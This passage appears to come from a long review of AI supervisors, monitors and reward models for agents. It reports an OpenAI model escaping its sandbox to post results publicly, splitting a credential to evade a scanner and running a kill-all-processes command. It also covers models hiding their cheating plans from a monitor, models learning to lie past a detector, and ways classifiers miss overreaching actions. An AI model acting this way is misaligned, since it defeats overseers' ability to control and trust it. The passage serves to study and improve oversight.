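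That gain came from combining the markers with nearly perfect rules, which few real tasks have. The rules alone could have blocked every unsafe move, but the agent would have had to think again each time. With the markers, the monitor can instead recover a good idea the agent has already had. The markers work better for short answers, such as a number or a move, than for a long report or program.

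### Waiting for signs of trouble

Agents often work in teams, in which one plans and others search the web or run programs. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, add a supervisor to such teams. Asking a language model to review every exchange would be expensive, so a simple filter with hand-written rules decides when to call it. The supervisor, SupervisorAgent, can then choose from a short list of actions that depends on the problem:

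| What sets off the filter | What SupervisorAgent may do |
|---|---|
| An explicit error, such as a failed command | advise the agent, correct the information it received, or call another agent to verify the facts |
| Repetitive or roundabout work | approve it, or advise a better approach |
| A very long result from a tool, such as a raw web page | replace it with a cleaned-up version |

The option to approve is useful because an agent that repeats an action can look stuck when it is making progress, such as when it pages through a long document.

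Lin and colleagues tested the supervisor on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, using GPT-4.1 as both supervisor and agents. They did not train the supervisor. The agents solved 50.9% of the tasks with or without supervision, but supervision cut average token use from about 528,000 per task to 371,000. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own tokens, about 15% of the total. Supervision added less than a minute and a half to each task.

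Shortening long results saved the most tokens, and without it the saving fell from 30% to 16%. Advice and error correction mattered more for accuracy, which dropped by two to three percentage points without either. Cleaning up results can also do harm, because Lin and colleagues found that agents use apparent clutter, such as the structure of a web page or a note that the text continues, to decide what to do next.

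Whether SupervisorAgent reduces token use depends on the baseline. When the researchers added it to another framework, AWorld, on 30 especially token-heavy tasks, the number of tasks solved rose from 7 to 11, but token use rose by 45%. The 37% reduction they report for AWorld is relative to a version that already had its own checking agent.

The filter also reacts to symptoms of a mistake, such as error messages and repetition, so an agent that refunds the wrong customer without producing either does not trigger any of its rules. A failed command does trigger a rule, but only after the command has run. SupervisorAgent is therefore better suited to saving effort than to preventing irreversible mistakes.

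In the AllSpark Team's *PILOT in the Loop* (2026), the supervised agent, called the worker, chooses when to report progress or ask questions. The software also alerts the supervisor if the worker fails or goes idle. The supervisor can queue advice for the worker's next turn or abort the run. The same model fills both roles without additional training, but the supervisor has its own context, which excludes the details of the work.

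With two open models, PILOT solved an average of 71.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Pi, the single agent that PILOT extends, solved 66.3%. The difference disappeared on one of two programming tests. Adding a supervisor can evidently help even when it brings no new knowledge, perhaps because it has not already committed to a failing approach. But a worker that is confidently wrong may not report or ask anything until it has finished.

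### Replaying runs to test an intervention

Comparing whole runs with and without a supervisor cannot show which interventions helped. An agent that succeeds after a hint might have succeeded on a second attempt without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests each intervention by returning to the moment before it and continuing the run both with and without it.

They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. The simulation is deterministic, so software can restore the exact state before any step. It then carries out the supervisor's replacement action and lets the same agent finish the task five times. It does the same with the agent's original action, as a control. The effect of the intervention is

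effect = success rate after the supervisor's action − success rate after the agent's own action.

When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 28% of the time. Without this control, a supervisor that did nothing useful would have appeared to rescue more than a quarter of the runs.

In the live test, the supervisor sees the work so far and the pending action before every refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment, and before the agent declares the task complete. It can let the action proceed or replace it, but it can step in only once per run, and nobody tells it whether the run will fail. The researchers used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success:

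| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Change in success, failing runs | Successful runs interrupted | Change in success, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
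| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0 |

The supervisors interrupted nearly every failing run, but even the best raised the success rate by less than half. Noticing a problem was easier than choosing one action that would fix it. Some failing runs also contain several separate mistakes, which no single action can fix.

False alarms did almost no damage. On average, the interrupted runs succeeded as often as they would have without the interruption, and the 0.8 points in the table equal one extra success in 125 attempts. Usually the supervisor had only issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent then completed the task. A wrongly cancelled order or a deleted database would be harder to recover from.

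The proportion of failing runs was also much higher than a business would accept. If only 50 runs in 1,000 were heading for failure and Gemini 3.8 Flash interrupted at the same rates, it would interrupt about 48 failing runs and rescue 23 of them, but it would also interrupt 76 successful ones. The figure of 76 is based on only two false alarms in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Canale and Soulis also kept only runs that failed or succeeded consistently when replayed, and borderline runs may be harder to judge.

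#### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also gave four of the supervisors the complete record of each failed run, told them the run had failed, and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised live. For the other three supervisors, the two results were too close to tell apart.

GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something. This accounted for 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. If an agent is about to refund too much, a supervisor can make it reread the refund policy, but the agent must still work out the amount and may repeat the mistake. Replacing the refund with the correct one fixes the mistake directly. A developer who picks a supervisor by how well it explains past failures could therefore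 choose the wrong model.

The results come from one simulated office with small models as the agents, and one of those models produced 41 of the 62 failures. Each supervisor's overall score is uncertain by around eight or nine points either way. The test does not establish which model is the best supervisor, but other researchers can use the method wherever software can restore an earlier state and check the result.

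### Monitoring sequences of actions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the project's own rules called for participants to submit their work on a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly.

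In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked the model when it used an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. As a result, the scanner never received the whole credential. A supervisor that judges each action separately could approve every step, because splitting a string of characters is normally harmless.

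OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reads the entire sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Each false alarm therefore takes up the user's attention, and a user who sees many may start resuming sessions without checking them.

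To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. In one missed action, the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because the command timed out. The severity of a missed action should depend on the harm it could have caused, since a similar command may not time out next time.

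The replay also lacked the kind of control that Canale and Soulis used. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour again, so a rerun without misbehaviour does not prove that a safeguard worked. The company restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Its first safeguards were deliberately cautious, and it has since tuned them to interrupt users less often.

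### Single actions in Claude Code

The classifier that approves Claude Code's actions missed 17% of real overreaching actions, according to error rates published by Anthropic. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something that resembled the user's approval as permission, without checking how far it extended. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

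Consent is harder to trace when an agent delegates work. When Claude Code hands a task to a second agent, Claude Code's instructions take the place of the user's messages in that agent's session, so everything in them appears authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews all of its actions in case a hostile web page misled the agent. The classifier can then only attach a warning to the results, because the actions have already happened.

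An outside test suggests that the classifier can do much worse when instructions are vague. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job. The classifier let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, a miss rate of 81%. Its false alarm rate was 20%. These figures are second-hand, and a language model did most of the labelling, so they are weaker evidence than a published study with its data. They also come from requests chosen to be difficult rather than from ordinary use.

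The same figures imply that only 91 of the 142 actions reached the classifier, which missed 64 of them. The other 51 actions belonged to categories that Claude Code lets through without a check, such as edits inside the project folder, so even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third of the actions in this test.

### Every step, or only the irreversible ones?

Skipping some actions saves time and avoids false alarms. Let *n* be the number of checks in a run, *c* the time each takes, and *q* the chance that a check wrongly interrupts a sound run. If the agent waits for every verdict, and false alarms occur independently, then

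total delay = *n* × *c*

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

In Canale and Soulis's simulation, a failing run had 66 steps on average, and a run had about 17 irreversible actions. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted 3 of the 25 successful runs, or 12%, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.75% for each check. GPT-6 Luna interrupted 32%. The table estimates what would happen if the supervisors checked all 66 steps at the same rates, assuming that they write 100 tokens a second:

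| | 17 irreversible actions | All 66 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm, GPT-6.1 Sol | 12% | 39% |
| Chance of a false alarm, GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 78% |
| Total delay, GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Total delay, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 minutes | 65 minutes |

The false alarm figures for all steps are probably too high, because a supervisor has less reason to object when an agent opens a document than when it issues a refund. The delay figures are more certain. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest-scoring supervisor, wrote nearly six times as much at each check as GPT-6.1 Sol, so a developer saves more by checking fewer steps when the supervisor is more careful.

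A supervisor may lose little by waiting to interrupt until the agent is about to take an irreversible action. When GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed failed runs, 90% of the corrections it proposed were at irreversible actions, and they raised the success rate by 48.2 points on average. If an agent reads the wrong policy, it does no harm until it sends a refund, and the supervisor can still substitute the right refund before then.

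Checking an agent only before irreversible actions works if the developer's list of those actions is complete. Claude Code's exemption for edits inside a project, for example, relies on the programmer noticing a bad edit in time. An agent can also prepare a harmful action through steps that are all reversible, as OpenAI's model did when it disguised the credential. The check should therefore also cover the steps that led up to the action. Reading those steps takes more computation. It also gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the supervisor, which is why Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier.

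Reasoning that has no effect outside the model involves no irreversible action before the answer. Checking it every few hundred tokens therefore mainly saves computation, and a reminder does little harm if the check is wrong. A developer can combine the two methods in an agent. A fast supervisor could follow the reversible steps and offer hints without making the agent wait, while a slower one could hold each irreversible action until it reaches a verdict. The agent would then wait 17 times instead of 66, and a false alarm about a reversible step would only produce an unnecessary hint.

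People are probably more useful when they review a plan before the work begins. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, but users at least seem to read them. If an approved plan named the branches to delete or the job to cancel, the classifier could also check each action against a clearer record of what the user consented to.

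## What happens when the supervisor's score becomes the training signal

Training an agent with its supervisor's score as the reward, as DeepSeek did for its proof generator, changes the agent itself, while blocking or correcting its actions does not. This training can remove many errors, but mainly those the supervisor could already catch.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and its supervisor catches 900 of them. If training on the supervisor's verdicts removes exactly those 900, the system makes a tenth as many errors, but the supervisor misses all 100 that remain. Its miss rate has risen from 10% to 100%, even though the supervisor itself hasn't changed. The result is worse if the system also learns to make the undetected errors more often because they earn a high score.

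### A trusted scorer and its imitation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect on GPT-3 models at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" scorer and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it, usually on 90,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against one of these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

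Both scores rose at first. With more optimisation, the imitation's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from those of the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ *P*(*y*) × log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)),

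where *Q*(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, *P*(*y*) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The logarithm is the natural one. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is zero. If a model used to give a certain answer 1% of the time and now always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

The simplest way to optimise against a scorer is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. This can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as before, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log *n*. Its value is

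KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the original model's average gold score at zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*).

The coefficient *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets how quickly the imitation's errors cancel it. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, it peaks at *d* = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and *n* lies between 147 and 148:

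| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four. The developer would not notice this from the imitation's score, which is highest in the last row. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers. It then successfully predicted the results of tests with up to 60,000.

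For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

with its own values of *α* and *β*. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further from the original for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe with one method tells a developer little about the other.

Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons why the imitation's score overstates quality. The first is that any high score is partly luck, so choosing the highest-scoring answer selects for luck as well as quality. Under simple assumptions, this makes the gain smaller than it looks but never turns it into a loss. The second is that the imitation has to score answers unlike any in its training data, and they attribute the fall in quality mostly to this. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the imitation may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra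 length stops helping.

Imitations were more robust when they were larger or trained on more data, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the imitation more, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited to two model sizes from 2022. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

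### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer training methods use no separate reward model and instead train the language model directly on people's preferences between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, as judged by GPT-4. The logarithmic curve fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so length was not the only weakness that training exploited.

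*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of training data to the law. If *M* is the number of comparisons that the scorer learned from and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, performance grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*).

While *K* is the smaller term, performance grows with √*K*, which is the *d* in the earlier curves. Once log *M* is the smaller term, further optimisation does not improve performance. The fit was very close in tests with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion.

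More data of the same kind raises the maximum performance slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises log *M* from 9.2 to 11.5, which improves performance by at most about 12%. The law leaves out constant factors, so a developer can't use it to calculate exactly when to stop.

### Penalising a model for its written reasoning

Gao and colleagues studied a supervisor that scores finished answers. Using a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as a training signal is riskier, because the monitor's usefulness depends on the model writing down its intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often wrote down their plans to cheat on a task very openly, and that a second language model could flag these plans.

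OpenAI then penalised a model in training for the reasoning that the monitor flagged. The monitor flagged less misbehaviour afterwards, but most of the misbehaviour continued, some of it undetected. A developer who judged the training by the number of flags would have concluded that the training had worked.

OpenAI therefore advises developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning. One reason developers might apply such pressure is to keep offensive or dangerous content out of the reasoning they show users. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning for users instead, which leaves the original unchanged for the monitor.

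### Training with a lie detector

Training against a monitor does not always end this way. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) produced both honest and deceptive models by training with the same kind of detector. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks an app whether anything has gone wrong with its recommendations, and the deceptive answer denies a fault recorded in the app's log.

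The experiment imitates a company with cheap labellers, who prefer lies unless someone warns them, and expensive labellers, who recognise lies. The detector, a probe, flags likely lies for the expensive labellers. A truthful answer scores 1 point, a flagged lie scores −1, and an undetected lie scores 2. A reward model learns from the resulting labels.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out several answers of its own to each question, with training on fixed pairs of answers written in advance. Three of the trained models gave these results:

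| Training method | Lies the detector missed during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 5% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 43% | 93% |
| Fixed pairs | 18% | 15% |

With reinforcement learning, the change was abrupt. Once the detector missed more than about 25% to 30% of lies, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers. That threshold is surprisingly low, because lying at random would score higher than telling the truth only if the detector missed more than two thirds of lies. If it misses 30%, a lie chosen at random scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points on average, compared with 1 point for the truth. The models did better than random because they could try many answers and learn which kinds of lie scored higher, which a model that learns from fixed pairs cannot do.

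A detector's average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because training concentrates on the cases it misses. The threshold also matters. When Cundy and Gleave set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of truthful answers, it missed about 32% of lies, compared with about 9% when they allowed it to wrongly flag 1%. For every 10,000 truthful answers, the 1% setting sends 90 more to an expensive labeller for review. That is a minor drawback here, since a false alarm does no other harm.

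A stronger penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model also reduced lying. At the 32% miss rate, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies with a weak penalty, but lying fell close to zero with a strong one. The strength of the penalty mattered much less at the 9% miss rate.

A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same miss rate, probably because it learned the detector's gaps more precisely. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn such gaps from fewer examples, which would require better detectors. But detectors also improve as models grow, so it is unclear which effect will be larger. They found no clear trend across the three model sizes they tested, up to eight billion parameters.

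The experiment does not show whether a model would learn to change its own activations if developers trained it directly against a probe, because the detector always read the original model's activations and affected training only through the labels. The results are also limited because the models had learned to be honest before the experiment began and all the tests used one dataset.

Cundy and Gleave cite another encouraging case. Papadatos and Freedman used a probe for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to help choose among several answers, and the chosen answers were less sycophantic. This fits the same pattern, because choosing among a limited number of answers is weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning.

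### Keeping one supervisor out of training

The most direct remedy is to have two supervisors and train on the verdicts of only one. The other can still raise alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend this to check whether a model has adapted to the detector used in training.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for automated graders that cannot see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader is the supervisor whose score becomes the reward. A separate live monitor checks for misaligned actions, and an alert system can call a staff member and pause the run. The monitor's verdict can therefore stop training without becoming part of the reward.

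Such a separation can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos. The error exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought (its written reasoning) to the reward function, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Redwood argues that Anthropic should already have changed its procedures after an earlier, smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. Developers could test for this fault by changing only the reasoning in stored answers and checking that the reward stays the same.

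Training can also still change the reasoning when it is hidden from the grader, since the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. The evidence on how reinforcement learning affects the reasoning is mixed. One measure is controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome". A model that cannot do this would probably struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time in long reasoning. In the accompanying study, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut controllability more than tenfold.

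OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is less optimistic. It reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, and that stronger base models can do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already warned that monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

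Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The reward uses no monitor, so the model has no monitor's verdict to optimise against. Monitoring improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, in one case by training against a monitor. But reasoning can predict an answer well without giving the real motive for it, so a developer would still need to test the repaired model for hidden misbehaviour.

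A held-out supervisor can lose its value even if its score never enters the reward, because a developer can still use the score to select models. Suppose 90 of every 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and the supervisor misses a fifth of these and raises no false alarms. It then passes 18 deceptive models and 10 honest ones, so a developer who repeats the training until a model passes will end up with a deceptive one 64% of the time. When the supervisor raises an alarm, the developer should instead find the cause, repair the training, and have a different supervisor check the new model.

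### Refreshing the supervisor

Another remedy is to retrain the supervisor on the system's latest outputs, so that it learns about the answers it has begun to misjudge. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If the developer divides a total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and trains a new scorer for each, every stage gains (*d*/*k*)(*α* − *β* log(*d*/*k*)). Adding up the *k* stages gives

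*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) + *βd* log *k*.

The last term is the gain from refreshing. With *α* = 1, *β* = 0.25 and *d* = 4, true quality is 2.6 with a single scorer and 4.0 with four scorers, each used for a distance of 1.

Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it. They assume that *α* and *β* stay the same for each new scorer and that the distances can be summed. The formula also cannot hold for very large *k*, since it would imply unlimited improvement. Refreshing the scorer does not reduce the error that comes from luck, which is included in *α*.

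Mathematics provides some practical support, since repeatedly training DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier and generator together helped. But a refresh cannot correct errors that the source of the labels never recognises, as with that verifier's automatic labels. In Cundy and Gleave's setting, the expensive labellers would have to review a random sample of the answers that the detector had passed, because all the undetected lies are in that group.

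### Limiting the optimisation

Developers can also stop before the true quality falls. They can choose from fewer answers in best-of-*n* selection, and in reinforcement learning they can end the training early or penalise the KL divergence. Because the training score keeps rising even after quality starts to fall, they have to find the stopping point with a trusted measure, such as expert ratings of a few hundred answers at regular intervals.

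Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve a model's true quality at any given distance from the original model and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Cundy and Gleave found that a strong penalty kept models honest. These results are consistent if the penalty only keeps a model close to where it started, which helps when the starting model is honest but also limits what the model can learn. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest reasoning models would accept a strong penalty, since those developers have been using weaker and weaker ones.

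A low KL divergence does not guarantee that a model is safe, because a small change concentrated on a few important questions can have a large effect. Suppose a model originally lies 1% of the time when someone asks about a safety fault, and after training it always lies. On those questions, the KL divergence is 4.6. If only one question in 1,000 concerns a safety fault and the other answers stay the same, the average over all questions is 0.0046, about a thousandth of the value at the peak in the best-of-*n* example. A developer would have to test questions about safety faults separately to notice the change.

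## How often a supervisor misses the same errors as the system it checks

A supervisor that developers keep out of training is useful only if it catches errors that the trained system still makes. Developers cannot tell this from its overall accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time can fail on entirely different cases or on exactly the same ones. Researchers measure the overlap by giving both models the same cases and counting how often both fail.

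### Arguing Machines

An early design used disagreement between two models as a sign that a person should step in. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) paired the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, whose software they could not inspect, with a neural network they had trained separately to steer from camera images. A simple program, the arbitrator, compared the two steering angles and alerted the driver if they differed too much.

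The arbitrator limited both angles to ten degrees either way, divided them by ten, and added up the differences over one second of video, or 30 frames. To reach the chosen threshold of 10, the two systems had to differ by an average of 3.3 degrees over that second. A lower threshold would catch smaller disagreements but interrupt the driver more often.

Fridman and colleagues tested the arbitrator on 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver or Autopilot itself ended the automatic steering. At the best threshold, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 9.6%, which the researchers report as 90.4% accuracy. If both rates were 9.6%, an hour of uneventful driving would contain about 350 seconds with a false alarm. That rate is acceptable for finding unusual scenes in recordings but far too high for alerting a driver.

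The second network was also less independent of Autopilot than it might seem, because it learned from 420 hours of Autopilot's driving. If Autopilot regularly followed misleading lane markings, the network could learn to follow them too, and the arbitrator would detect no disagreement between the two.

A second experiment gives a clearer measure of shared error. Two image-recognition networks, ResNet and VGG, labelled about 50,000 photographs and disagreed on 23.3% of them. The researchers assumed that a person would label every photograph they reviewed correctly:

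| Method | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| ResNet alone | 25.2% |
| Person reviews a random 23.3% | 19.3% |
| Person reviews the disagreements | 10.7% |

Reviewing the disagreements removed more than half of the errors. The remaining errors, 10.7% of the photographs, are those where both networks gave the same wrong label. The reviewer never sees these, so even a perfect one cannot remove them. They make up 42% of ResNet's errors. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, VGG would have been wrong on only 29% of ResNet's errors, the same as its rate on all the photographs, and would rarely have chosen the same wrong label out of 1,000. The 2017 version claimed that disagreement could "arbitrarily" improve accuracy, but a later version drops that word.

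### A measure of shared mistakes

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. Let *c*_obs be the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *c*_exp the share expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. Then

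CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. If the models have accuracies *a*_1 and *a*_2 and each question has *n* options,

*c*_exp = *a*_1*a*_2 + (1 − *a*_1)(1 − *a*_2)/(*n* − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

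Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, which makes *c*_exp about 0.653. These invented pairs show how CAPA behaves:

| How the errors relate | Both right | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers | CAPA | First model's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 64% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0 | 7% |
| Same questions, different answers | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.42 | 0% |
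| Partly the same | 72% | 8% | 4% | 0.42 | 40% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

The last column is the miss rate of a supervisor that answers each question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. CAPA is the same in the second and third rows, but the supervisor misses none of the errors in one case and 40% in the other. CAPA is useful for comparing many models, but a developer choosing a supervisor for a particular system should also count how often the supervisor repeats that system's errors.

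### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers, and many avoid letting a model judge itself. Goel and colleagues tested whether choosing a different model is enough. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The researchers calculated CAPA from the same models' answers to a multiple-choice version of the questions.

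All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

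Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, graded other models using each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge then accepts every wrong answer it shares and rejects every right answer to a question it got wrong, even if it doesn't recognise whose answer it is reading. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. A weak supervisor would therefore wrongly flag some of a strong system's best answers.

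### Learning from a dissimilar supervisor

Similarity also limits what a system can learn from its supervisor. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a large model on labels from a smaller one that can already do the task. Goel and colleagues did this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, training raised the large models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% scored by the small models that supplied the labels.

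The large models gained more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to the small model's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers also trained each large model on correct labels. That version still missed some test questions that the small model answered correctly. The large model trained on the small model's labels got 42% of these right, so it had probably learned something new from the small model. This is encouraging for joint training, though all the models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

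### Do better models make more similar errors?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA, their measure of how similar models' errors are, rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend. If the trend continues, AI supervisors will become more likely to make the same errors as the models they check, while developers depend on them more because errors are harder for people to find.

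Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure, the share of cases in which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

| Source of the answers | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

The figures for random agreement assume that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option, which makes the observed agreement look more surprising than it is. But even if two models agree only because one wrong option is especially plausible, the supervisor still misses the error. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more even after adjusting for these factors. One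 model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. A developer who buys a supervisor from another company therefore can't assume that its errors will be independent of those of the system it checks.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests that the strongest models don't necessarily make similar errors. It compares how far models' responses deviate from what 62 tasks call for. One group of models had an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after adjusting for question difficulty. But the correlation between Claude and Gemini, two high-fidelity models, was only 0.12. With 62 tasks, the true value for that pair could plausibly be between about −0.1 and 0.4.

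### Models that judge their own work

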